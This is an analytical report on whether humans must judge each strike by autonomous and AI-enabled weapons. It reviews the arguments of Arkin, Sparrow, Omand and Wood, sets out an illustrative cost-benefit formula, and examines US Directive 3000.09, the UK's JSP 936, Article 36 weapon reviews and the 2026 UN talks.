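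Anyone who insists on human judgement at the moment of every strike must either forbid this radar-homing missile or explain why the pilot's decision is enough. The pilot assessed the radar but not the school whose roof it was on. The missile's seeker responds to radar signals and cannot distinguish a school from a barracks, so only someone who had examined the site beforehand could have spared the school, and a rule requiring a person to approve each launch would have made no difference.

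Long use does not prove that the missile is acceptable, since armed forces may have got used to a bad trade-off. But the example shows that we need to know what a person had found out before making the last decision, as well as when they made it. Horowitz himself says that the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous weapon. One rule about responsibility can therefore apply to every weapon, even if the point at which a person has to exercise judgement varies.

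### Fewer wrongful strikes

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he did not claim they could behave perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors than a person, and can combine information from more sources faster. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already expects, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some crimes.

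Arkin supported his low opinion of human conduct with a US Army Surgeon General's survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

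These figures describe troops who met civilians face to face, and few of them concern decisions to fire, so we can infer little from them about an analyst who checks a target image in an office. Arkin's point about self-protection also supports using unmanned weapons in general, not autonomous ones in particular, because the operator of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger from the target and can therefore wait before firing.

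Arkin acknowledged that daunting problems remained, including how to put the law into a form that a machine can apply and how to tell combatants from non-combatants. Sparrow thought Arkin had badly underestimated the second task. A machine that hunts armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It must also count the unarmed people nearby, including children, to assess proportionality. Even perfect recognition would not be enough, because in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Better image recognition since 2016 helps a machine tell a rifle from an umbrella, but not whether a tank in a playground is still in military use.

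These difficulties shrink in the restricted settings where Sparrow saw a case for autonomous targeting, but he doubted that anyone could ethically use an autonomous weapon against insurgents, or against infantry in a city, for the foreseeable future. He also objected to Arkin's test itself, which approves a weapon if it does better than soldiers. He argued that this judges the weapon essentially by its consequences, which people who think a killing can wrong someone regardless of the overall outcome will not accept. Sparrow ultimately supported a ban, although he thought its theoretical foundations were weaker than other critics had claimed.

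David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission on drones in 2014 which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In June 2026 he said he had changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from those remarks, he attributes the change to generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code. He now thinks it should be possible to train a machine to act ethically, though he still regards a crowded city as a much harder setting than a declared minefield at sea.

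Omand argues that a person deciding whether to fire is making trade-offs between how sure they are of the target, how many civilians might die and whether it is safe to wait. Commanders could assign weights to these considerations in advance, and the machine would apply them and log what it did. If it went wrong, the commander who set the weights would be accountable. Omand believes that people could inspect and challenge this process more easily than a decision somebody made in three seconds under fire.

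This is a prediction, and Omand cites no trial in which a machine has done it. Horowitz, who does not oppose autonomous weapons, thinks the AI company Anthropic is probably right about the limits of using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to power them. If so, much of the progress that impressed Omand is not yet usable in the weapons he has in mind. The log is a more solid advantage, but Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, distinguishes between reconstructing how a system reached an output and holding a person to account for it. A log supplies evidence, but holding a commander to account also requires someone willing to use it.

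Filler also rejects the claim that machines are morally superior because they apply the law more consistently. A system trained in cities may reliably flag some behaviour as hostile, and still flag it in the countryside, where it is ordinary civilian activity. But he does not think that refusing AI frees a commander from moral responsibility. If a well-constrained system would reduce civilian deaths, a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable deaths. The argument from outcomes therefore depends on evidence about a particular weapon in a particular setting. That evidence will be easiest to collect for weapons that attack a few distinctive objects, and hardest for those that would operate among civilians.

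### Threats that arrive too fast

The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles. Omand, like the UK Ministry of Defence, cites hypersonic missiles. He also imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz facing an advanced drone swarm. According to Horowitz, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If a person had to approve each shot, a gun such as Phalanx would be useless against the attacks navies bought it to stop.

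The crew still exercise judgement when they decide that the danger justifies the automatic mode, and officials have already decided what the gun may shoot at. Filler describes responsibility as shifting "upstream", to rules of engagement, limits on the operation and the decision to authorise it. He adds that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental ballistic missile also shortened the time for decisions. Deciding in advance works fairly well at sea because most fast objects that fly at a warship in wartime are hostile, although some, like the Iranian airliner, are not.

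Speed is a much weaker reason to take people out of decisions when one's own side is attacking. A defender must respond before an incoming missile hits, but an attacker can usually choose when to bomb a building. Omand writes that people are leaving moment-to-moment decisions because events leave no alternative, "not because anyone has chosen this". That is true of a warship under missile attack, but not of a headquarters that buys software to produce targets faster and then finds that its lawyers cannot keep up. Some attacks do have real deadlines, such as when a mobile rocket launcher is about to drive away, but missing one usually means losing an opportunity, not a ship. RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* quotes Peter Roberts, the think-tank's director of military sciences, who warns that AI systems will also make bad decisions, "just faster".

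### Lost links

Sometimes an operator has time to judge a strike but loses contact with the weapon. Horowitz says that Russian jamming constantly interrupted Ukrainian pilots as they flew one-way attack drones. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, but the cable can be cut. Another is what he calls last-mile autonomy, in which a drone that loses its link in the last kilometre continues to the target and hits it, perhaps using a stored library of permitted targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control.

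Sparrow saw the same pressure well before the present war. Controlling long-range drones remotely requires satellite capacity that few states have, and an enemy would probably attack the satellites early in a major conflict. A submarine in combat has to keep radio silence to avoid detection, so nobody can steer an unmanned one remotely.

These facts justify some kinds of autonomy better than others. A drone that continues towards a vehicle its operator has already picked is close to a fire-and-forget missile. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. A bus might arrive in that time, but the target itself is unlikely to change. If the drone instead starts searching for a vehicle to attack, it is an autonomous weapon. Jamming prevents anyone from supervising its choice, but that is no reason to expect it to choose well.

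Designers could also make the drone abandon its attack when it loses the link. This would waste a drone and let a target escape, and under constant jamming it might make the weapon nearly useless. Whether these losses are acceptable depends mostly on who else is near the target. Jamming may also disrupt the drone's own systems, as well as cutting off the operator. A Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May 2026, and TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* suggests Russian electronic interference with autonomous systems as a possible explanation.

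### Adversaries who will not hold back

A British defence official told the Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Omand says that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force without a human decision, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban them. He asks whether European countries can in good conscience send their forces to fight such weapons without their own. *Autonomous AI warfare* (Dix, 2026) recounts that the British armed forces minister, Al Carns, has spoken of taking the human out of the loop "when required".

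An adversary's conduct is a reason to give up human judgement only where keeping it would leave one's own forces exposed. If an enemy's drones attack within seconds, the defender needs something that reacts within seconds, but this is the argument from speed again. If the enemy bombs blocks of flats without checking who lives there, doing the same protects nobody, and each side still has its duties to civilians under the law of war, even if the other ignores them.

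Competition also makes mistakes more likely. Filler warns that the urge to keep pace can lead armed forces to field systems before anyone fully understands their limits. Horowitz is more confident, arguing that commanders have a strong incentive to insist on reliable weapons because their lives depend on them. That incentive is real, but it is mainly to have weapons that hit the enemy and avoid hitting their own side. It does much less to protect civilians, because a commander's survival does not depend on sparing them.

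Unlike Omand, Sparrow argued that a global treaty may be the only way to prevent the development of autonomous weapons if rivalry between states drives it.

### Systems that extend a person's will and systems that replace it

Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that software which only recommends targets can be more dangerous than a weapon that fires by itself. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) distinguishes "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems.

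A will-extending system carries out what its user has decided. For example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, knows what the weapon can and cannot recognise, and sends it there. Wood holds that every armoured vehicle the weapon attacks is a target because the combatant willed it. With a will-offloading system, the user stops deciding. For example, an analyst receives a recommendation from the software, assumes it reflects more factors than she could consider, and approves it. She formally made the final choice, but on Wood's account she was no longer acting as a moral agent.

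People control an autonomous weapon through the limits they set beforehand. Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop. He imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when tanks are still in the field but farmers are not. They can also make it switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. A soldier about to throw a grenade into a building has to think ahead in the same way, because a grenade cannot discriminate between targets at all.

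With decision support, people see the machine's recommendation before they think through the decision themselves. Wood believes that this order makes them susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. Experiments would have to measure how often they miss the machine's errors.

A person can have control of a weapon in Wood's sense without judging the use of force well. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of his gun and is simply using it criminally. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Such a drone may carry out its user's will perfectly, but whether the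 attack is lawful depends on what the user knew about the area.

The distinction also applies better to ways of using a system than to the system. An officer in a hurry can launch an autonomous weapon on its default settings, with no more thought than the analyst gave to her recommendation. A careful analyst can study the raw images first and then use the software to test her own conclusion. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision support replaces a person's judgement. He also assumes that those who deploy autonomous weapons act in good faith, would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field, and says he is not necessarily arguing for autonomous weapons. Even with these reservations, he gives a good reason not to assume that last-moment approval is worth more than careful limits set an hour earlier.

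### When reviewing a target does more good than harm

The same rule on human review can save lives with one weapon but lead to more deaths with another, as a simple calculation shows. The formula is this report's own, and the numbers are invented. Suppose software nominates a target, and a commander can either strike at once or have a person review it first.

- p is the chance that the target is wrong.
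- d is the chance that review catches a wrong target.
- H is the harm that a wrongful strike does.
- f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a valid target.
- M is the loss from missing a valid target.
- D is the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected harm from a wrongful strike is p·H. Review prevents a fraction d of that harm, which saves p·d·H. But the reviewer will also reject some valid targets, at an expected cost of (1−p)·f·M, and everyone has to wait, at a cost of D. Review pays when

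p·d·H > (1−p)·f·M + D

Let p be 0.05, H 100, f 0.05 and M 10. The results then depend on d and D.

| Situation | d | D | Harm avoided | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried review | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.475 | Yes |
| Hurried review | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.475 | No |
| Incoming missile | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 20.475 | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, the hurried review would become worthwhile once reviewers caught about 30% of the wrong targets. More time or a better screen might be enough to achieve that, but neither would make review worthwhile in the missile case. Even a perfect reviewer, who caught every error and never rejected a valid target, would prevent a loss of only 5 while causing a loss of 20. If the object on the radar might be an airliner, however, H could be far higher than 100, and above about 820 even the missile review would be worthwhile.

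A more accurate machine weakens the case for review, as Arkin would expect. If fewer than about 3% of nominated targets are wrong, the unhurried review is no longer worthwhile. But a ministry can make this argument only if it knows how often its targets are wrong and what harm the errors do. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. If this criticism is right, the ministry lacks some of the figures it would need.

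Even good figures would not settle the matter. Under the formula, a large enough military gain can outweigh a wrongful death, which proponents of the dignity argument deny. The formula also gives the same result whether or not anybody can fairly be held responsible for the death. A navy might correctly conclude that reviewing each shot is not worthwhile and still need an officer who understands the gun well enough to be held responsible for switching it on.

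The formula also leaves out escalation, because it covers only one target at a time. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a week and 5% of the strikes are wrongful. New software cuts that rate to 2% but allows 1,000 strikes a week, so wrongful strikes rise from 5 a week to 20. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, as well as what would make weapons comply with the law. Filler has a related worry that when software built to predict an enemy's intentions confidently forecasts an attack, the choice to start killing can look like managing a risk.

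### How the arguments apply to the five types

There is little to dispute about a fire-and-forget missile that a gunner aims at a vehicle in plain view. A second approval in flight would require a radio link that the enemy could jam, and it would only review a decision made seconds earlier. The argument is different for a missile that searches for its target on arrival, like the radar-seeking missile Horowitz describes. Its users need to know much more about the area before launch, and the longer the missile can search, the less useful that knowledge will be.

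The case for not requiring human approval of each shot is strongest for a ship's close-in defences against missiles. Delay may result in the loss of the ship, few other objects resemble an incoming missile, and destroying one violates no one's dignity. Jamming is irrelevant because the crew are on board. The crew must still judge when to turn on the automatic mode, and they need a stronger reason to do so near a civilian air route than in the open ocean.

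Loitering munitions and attack drones are harder cases. If jamming cuts the operator's link to a drone, that is a good reason to let it finish an attack the operator has begun, but a poor reason to let it search for lorries near a town. The need for human judgement also depends on the kind of target. A weapon that attacks only radars has a fairly simple recognition task, though it may still kill passers-by. Context matters more for a weapon that looks for vehicles, and the dignity objection applies in full to one that looks for people. Speed rarely strengthens the case for autonomy in loitering munitions, since a weapon built to wait over an area can often wait a little longer while somebody checks the target.

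Few of the reasons for limiting human judgement apply to decision-support systems. The reviewer sits in a headquarters, so an enemy cannot prevent the decision by cutting a link to the weapon, and many targets leave time for a proper check. The software may well reduce errors. But a rule that a person must approve each strike would change nothing, because a person already does. To meet Wood's objection, a rule would have to govern how much time reviewers get, what they can see, and how many targets they must handle in a day.

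The need for human judgement over groups of cooperating drones depends heavily on whether they are defending or attacking. One operator cannot follow fifty drones at once, jamming may cut off all of them together, and an enemy swarm may allow only seconds for a response. These are good reasons to let a group act on its own to defend a ship against other drones, but much weaker reasons to let it attack on land. If the tanks an operator approved have scattered, nobody has judged the vehicles the drones now find. A single bad setting may also cause every drone to make the same mistake. Somebody would have to understand how the whole group behaves when the plan fails, which is harder to test than the behaviour of one drone. Escalation is also a particularly strong concern, because one officer could start dozens of attacks with a single order.

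## What national rules and treaty proposals require of weapon designers

The case for having a person judge every strike is much weaker for a ship's gun than for a drone that hunts lorries near a town, and American rules already treat the two differently. How strongly a text endorses human judgement matters less to a designer than which features it requires and who can reject a weapon.

### The American design clause

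The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public edition of Directive 3000.09. Its central clause is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators an appropriate level of judgement about using force.

The clause applies to the weapon, not to the person using it. Suppose a drone's control screen shows a picture of each vehicle the drone is about to attack, gives the operator ten seconds to look, and has a button that cancels the attack. This design complies because it allows the operator to exercise judgement, even if the operator exercises none and turns to another task while every attack goes ahead. Engineers could build a drone that requires more of the operator, such as one that will not attack until the operator has opened the picture and recorded what it shows, but the clause does not require them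 to.

Elsewhere, the directive does place duties on people. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgement. The directive comes closest to requiring people to use judgement when it reproduces the 2020 ethical principles. Under the first principle, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". That principle covers only AI, so it does not apply to an old automatic gun. An official could also claim to satisfy it by carefully approving a weapon months before anyone fires it.

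The directive is more specific about how the weapon must behave. The weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check these requirements; for example, a drone that keeps searching for targets after its allotted hour has failed. But the system's status doesn't include information about the target, so a screen could show the battery, the radio link and the operating mode without showing who is standing next to the targeted vehicle.

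The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, so the directive covers software that does this as part of a weapon. A headquarters decision-support program that ranks targets for whichever aircraft is free seems to be excluded because it is not a weapon system, unless officials count it as part of one.

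American diplomats were already defending the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2016, four years before the department adopted its AI principles, so the phrase cannot have come from the principles. The 2023 edition of the directive links the two by requiring that AI in weapons be consistent with the principles and that named officials work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

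### What testers must establish

The testing duties apply however the department buys a weapon. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the initial operational tests, any change to the system requires new tests to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data. Before the weapon enters service, the programme must have shown that they can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

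This last duty could change a design. If a drone starts mistaking combine harvesters for rocket launchers in its first week of use, its makers need a way to fix the recognition software before the next attack, and they have to plan for that when they choose the software and the hardware it runs on.

The directive contains no figures and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the research priorities that an under secretary oversees. Designers must minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. That is sensible, since a weapon that never attacks is useless, but somebody still has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

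### The senior review

Unless it qualifies for an exemption, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

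At the first review, the officials must verify that the design will allow appropriate judgement when commanders plan for and use the weapon as they expect to. They must also check that its targeting logic and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are plans to test the weapon and keep its AI consistent with the ethical principles. At the second review, the officials require demonstrations instead of plans.

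The officials' first review may come late, because for all but major programmes formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, by which point engineers have settled the outline of the weapon. The officials can still demand a different control screen, but rejecting the whole concept means discarding a good deal of work.

A flowchart in the directive helps staff work out whether a weapon needs the senior review. It asks, in effect:

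1. Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects, not people, to defend crewed vessels, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only against objects?

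If the answer to any of the chart's four questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. Otherwise it goes to the three officials, who have explicit power to refuse it. If they do not approve it, the chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

| Type of system | Likely treatment | What the treatment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | Exempt as semi-autonomous | Procedures that keep other objects out of the seeker's view |
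| Close-in defence on a crewed ship | Exempt | A person can intervene, and the targets are objects |
| Loitering munition sent to find a kind of target | Senior review | A kind of target is not a "specific target group" |
| Decision-support system at a headquarters | Apparently outside the directive | Whether officials count it as part of a weapon system |
| Cooperating drones attacking on land | Exempt or reviewed | Whether a person has selected a particular formation |

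The exemptions broadly follow the arguments about speed and about objects as targets. Just Security treated it as an open question whether an operator who picks a broad class such as "any armoured vehicle" has selected a target group. Under the definition in the directive's glossary, neither a general class nor a particular model of tank counts as a target group. The definition does not settle the case of a formation that has scattered before the drones arrive.

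Several of these categories depend on how people intend to use a weapon rather than on what it can do. A missile that locks on to its target after launch is semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose. If they fire it carelessly, the same missile will home in on whatever it finds. A drone with the hardware to choose its own targets can apparently avoid the senior review if nobody intends it to operate that way. Commanders then need approval to modify it or use it differently, and staff are supposed to document why it needed no review. These procedures are useful safeguards, but they do not change the drone's hardware.

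The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The design clause, the testing duties and the legal review still apply under a waiver, so the weapon must still allow appropriate judgement, but the three officials no longer have to check that it does.

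### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Secretary of War, the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an updated directive within 90 days, and orders yearly reviews after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new text seems to have become public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

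The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. Trump wants AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition restores outcomes, which the Pentagon left out of its principles in 2020. But the memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force. The control it requires is partly control over suppliers, since officials must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces rely on, or materially alter it without the government's approval. The Pentagon could have complete control of a weapon in that sense even if its operator had no time to judge a strike.

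A separate Pentagon document suggests that some officers expect humans to have a smaller role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require it.

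The Pentagon could weaken the directive considerably without changing the phrase about judgement, for example by widening the exemptions or letting a more junior official grant waivers. When a new edition appears, we will probably learn more from the list of weapons that must go to the three officials than from the opening statement of policy.

### The British weapons annex

In the annex on lethal autonomous weapons in its 2022 policy, the UK Ministry of Defence states that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It calls weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable".

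The annex forbids less than it seems to, because the ministry counts limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. A drone that hunts vehicles inside a marked area for one hour and then switches itself off has such limits. The annex clearly rules out weapons whose users set no meaningful limits, but few commanders would want those. Whether it also rules out the drone depends on who decides if an hour and a marked area are enough, and the ministry leaves that decision to each case.

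Elsewhere in the policy, the ministry explains its wish to "enable – rather than constrain" by comparing AI with electricity. People who plan a major system decide what they want without first asking whether electricity will make it unsafe. Engineers then deal with the dangers through design, manufacture and use. The ministry thinks limits imposed at the start would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

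The comparison works well for AI as a component, since the same image-recognition software might sort spare parts or find tanks, and it would be unreasonable to forbid it before anyone knew its purpose. But it works badly for a weapon that selects people to kill. Someone who thinks such a weapon violates human dignity objects to what it does, so making it work better would not answer the objection. The ministry suggests that the trouble may lie in "how" a capability works and not in "what" it is for, which leaves little room for this objection.

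That makes the policy's statement that some concepts "may prove impossible to deliver" safely and responsibly more important than it looks, because it at least accepts that a weapon concept could fail altogether. But the policy gives no test for recognising such a concept and does not make anyone responsible for ruling it out.

### How JSP 936 decides who signs

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns the British principles into instructions for staff. It covers AI in decision-support tools as well as in weapons, so it reaches the targeting software that the American directive apparently misses. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. A project goes through roughly these stages:

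1. At the outset, the project assesses its AI against the ethical principles and for possible harms. It repeats the assessment if a material change alters the risk.
2. Each use of the AI receives a risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be.
3. The rating determines who must approve the use. Minor and moderate risks stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project, such as one of the armed services, which may delegate the decision. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.
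4. Senior leaders review the risks and keep evidence of their decisions. Each of the ministry's large divisions appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance every year.

The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if all the planned safeguards were in place and working. This is a common way to manage risk, but it can understate the danger of weapons that rely on a human check. Suppose a team is developing software that sometimes labels lorries as rocket launchers, and the risk without safeguards is severe. The team adds a rule that an operator must confirm every label, assumes that operators will catch most mistakes, and lowers the rating to moderate. An official well below the second permanent secretary can now approve the project. If tired operators accept nearly everything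 the software shows them, the risk is still severe, and the official who approved the project was too junior to accept it.

AI that helps to produce "kinetic effects", such as explosions, merits special attention, but a team must refer it to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if the ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership.

JSP 936 requires development or deployment to halt "until risks can be sufficiently managed" if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent, or there is a risk of catastrophe. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. The relevant paragraph does not specify which official must order a halt, and it treats the halt as temporary. In the cover note, the ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much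 more likely" that staff who follow the process will find a way to do so.

Some of the compulsory steps concern the design itself and could change the weapon if engineers took them seriously. A team must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the machine, so that humans stay in control of the system's effects and accountable for them. The principles leave a gap between understanding an output and answering for an outcome, and this requirement partly closes it because effects are outcomes. The team must also state where human involvement occurs in every agreed context of use, and must limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function.

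Other provisions are less strict. Designers "should", rather than must, provide a screen that helps users understand the system's behaviour. The ministry also accepts that it may be unable to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Knowing the overall risk may be enough for an interceptor that engineers have fired hundreds of times at test missiles, but it is much less help to a commander who has to decide about one building. A team that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirements if it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes the whole publication as an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

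### What a weapon review adds

All of these are internal policies, which a government can rewrite. Weapon reviews have a firmer basis in treaty law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers studying and developing a weapon as well as buying it, so a lawyer can raise a problem before engineers have built anything. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including modified ones.

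A legal review can reject a weapon or approve it with conditions. A lawyer might find a vehicle-hunting drone lawful in an empty desert but unlawful near a town, and the designers might respond by building in a map of places where it cannot attack. For a weapon with AI, the review is only as good as the test results the lawyer receives, and a lawyer who has seen results only from the desert cannot say much about how the drone would perform near a town.

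The review is also narrower than the principles, because it tests only whether a weapon is lawful. On Sari's reading, the law does not require a person to make every decision about a target, so a weapon that verifies its targets well enough might pass even if no human ever judged a strike. Anyone who wants human judgement for reasons of dignity or restraint therefore has to rely on policy.

American officials want some of these reviews to go faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on counter-drone weapons that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued on 28 September 2026. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders must treat delay itself as a risk.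 The ten-day figure comes from the September text, and Hegseth had issued a corrected version by 10 November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

A ten-day deadline is probably reasonable for a gun that shoots at small drones, because the targets are objects and the ten days begin only once the evidence is complete. The rule about rejections is more troubling, because if officials must justify a refusal in writing to their superiors, those who are hesitant have a reason to approve the weapon. The order covers only counter-drone systems, but it would matter a great deal if the Pentagon treated attack drones the same way.

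### The UN talks

States have tried to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Their Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

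About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but failed to get consensus. Russia's procedural objections had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

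Designers therefore have no new treaty rule on human control to follow, only proposals that differ in how much they would leave to interpretation. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Britain said in its 2022 annex that it preferred to develop norms and positive obligations showing how states can use autonomy lawfully, while identifying the characteristics that would make a weapon inherently unable to comply with the law.

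The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be fairly easy for an engineer to apply, since it would exclude any autonomous weapon designed to recognise and attack human beings. The American directive makes a similar distinction between people and objects, but a weapon that targets people goes to three officials for review and may still be approved.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply. If a drone misidentifies two vehicles in every hundred, its users can predict roughly how many mistakes it will make over a long campaign, but not which vehicles it will misidentify. The experts would have to decide which kind of predictability they meant. They must also satisfy both states that want binding prohibitions and states that oppose them, so they are strongly tempted to settle on a phrase about human control that is flexible enough for everyone to accept.

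### Whether "appropriate" means anything

Campaigners at Human Rights Watch and at Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article, argue that "appropriate" is empty because a government that promises appropriate human judgement can later describe almost any arrangement as appropriate. Just Security, which wants the directive updated rather than replaced, concedes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition.

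Defenders reply that one standard has to fit many systems. A rule that gave every operator ten seconds and a clear picture before each shot would make a ship's missile defences useless, and it would be far too lax for a headquarters planning to bomb a list of buildings next week.

The standard must vary between weapons, as its defenders say, but that doesn't justify leaving it undefined for any particular weapon. Before development began, a programme could write down who has to judge what, at which moment, with what information and in how much time. Testers could then check whether operators manage it. The entries for the ship's gun and the bombing list would be very different, and nobody could quietly change either to suit what the engineers had built. JSP 936 comes close to this by requiring teams to state where human involvement occurs in each context of use, but it does not require them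 to state how long a person needs or what that person must be able to see. The American reviewers must verify that a design allows appropriate judgement, but the directive contains no criteria for recognising it.

A different adjective would not make the requirement much clearer. The campaign group Article 36 has long called for "meaningful human control", which Just Security finds equally ambiguous. The British ministry already uses both "meaningful" and "context-appropriate", and combining them makes neither easier to test. Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, sat on the ethics panel that advised the ministry on its principles, but the ministry did not involve the panel in its policy on autonomous weapons.

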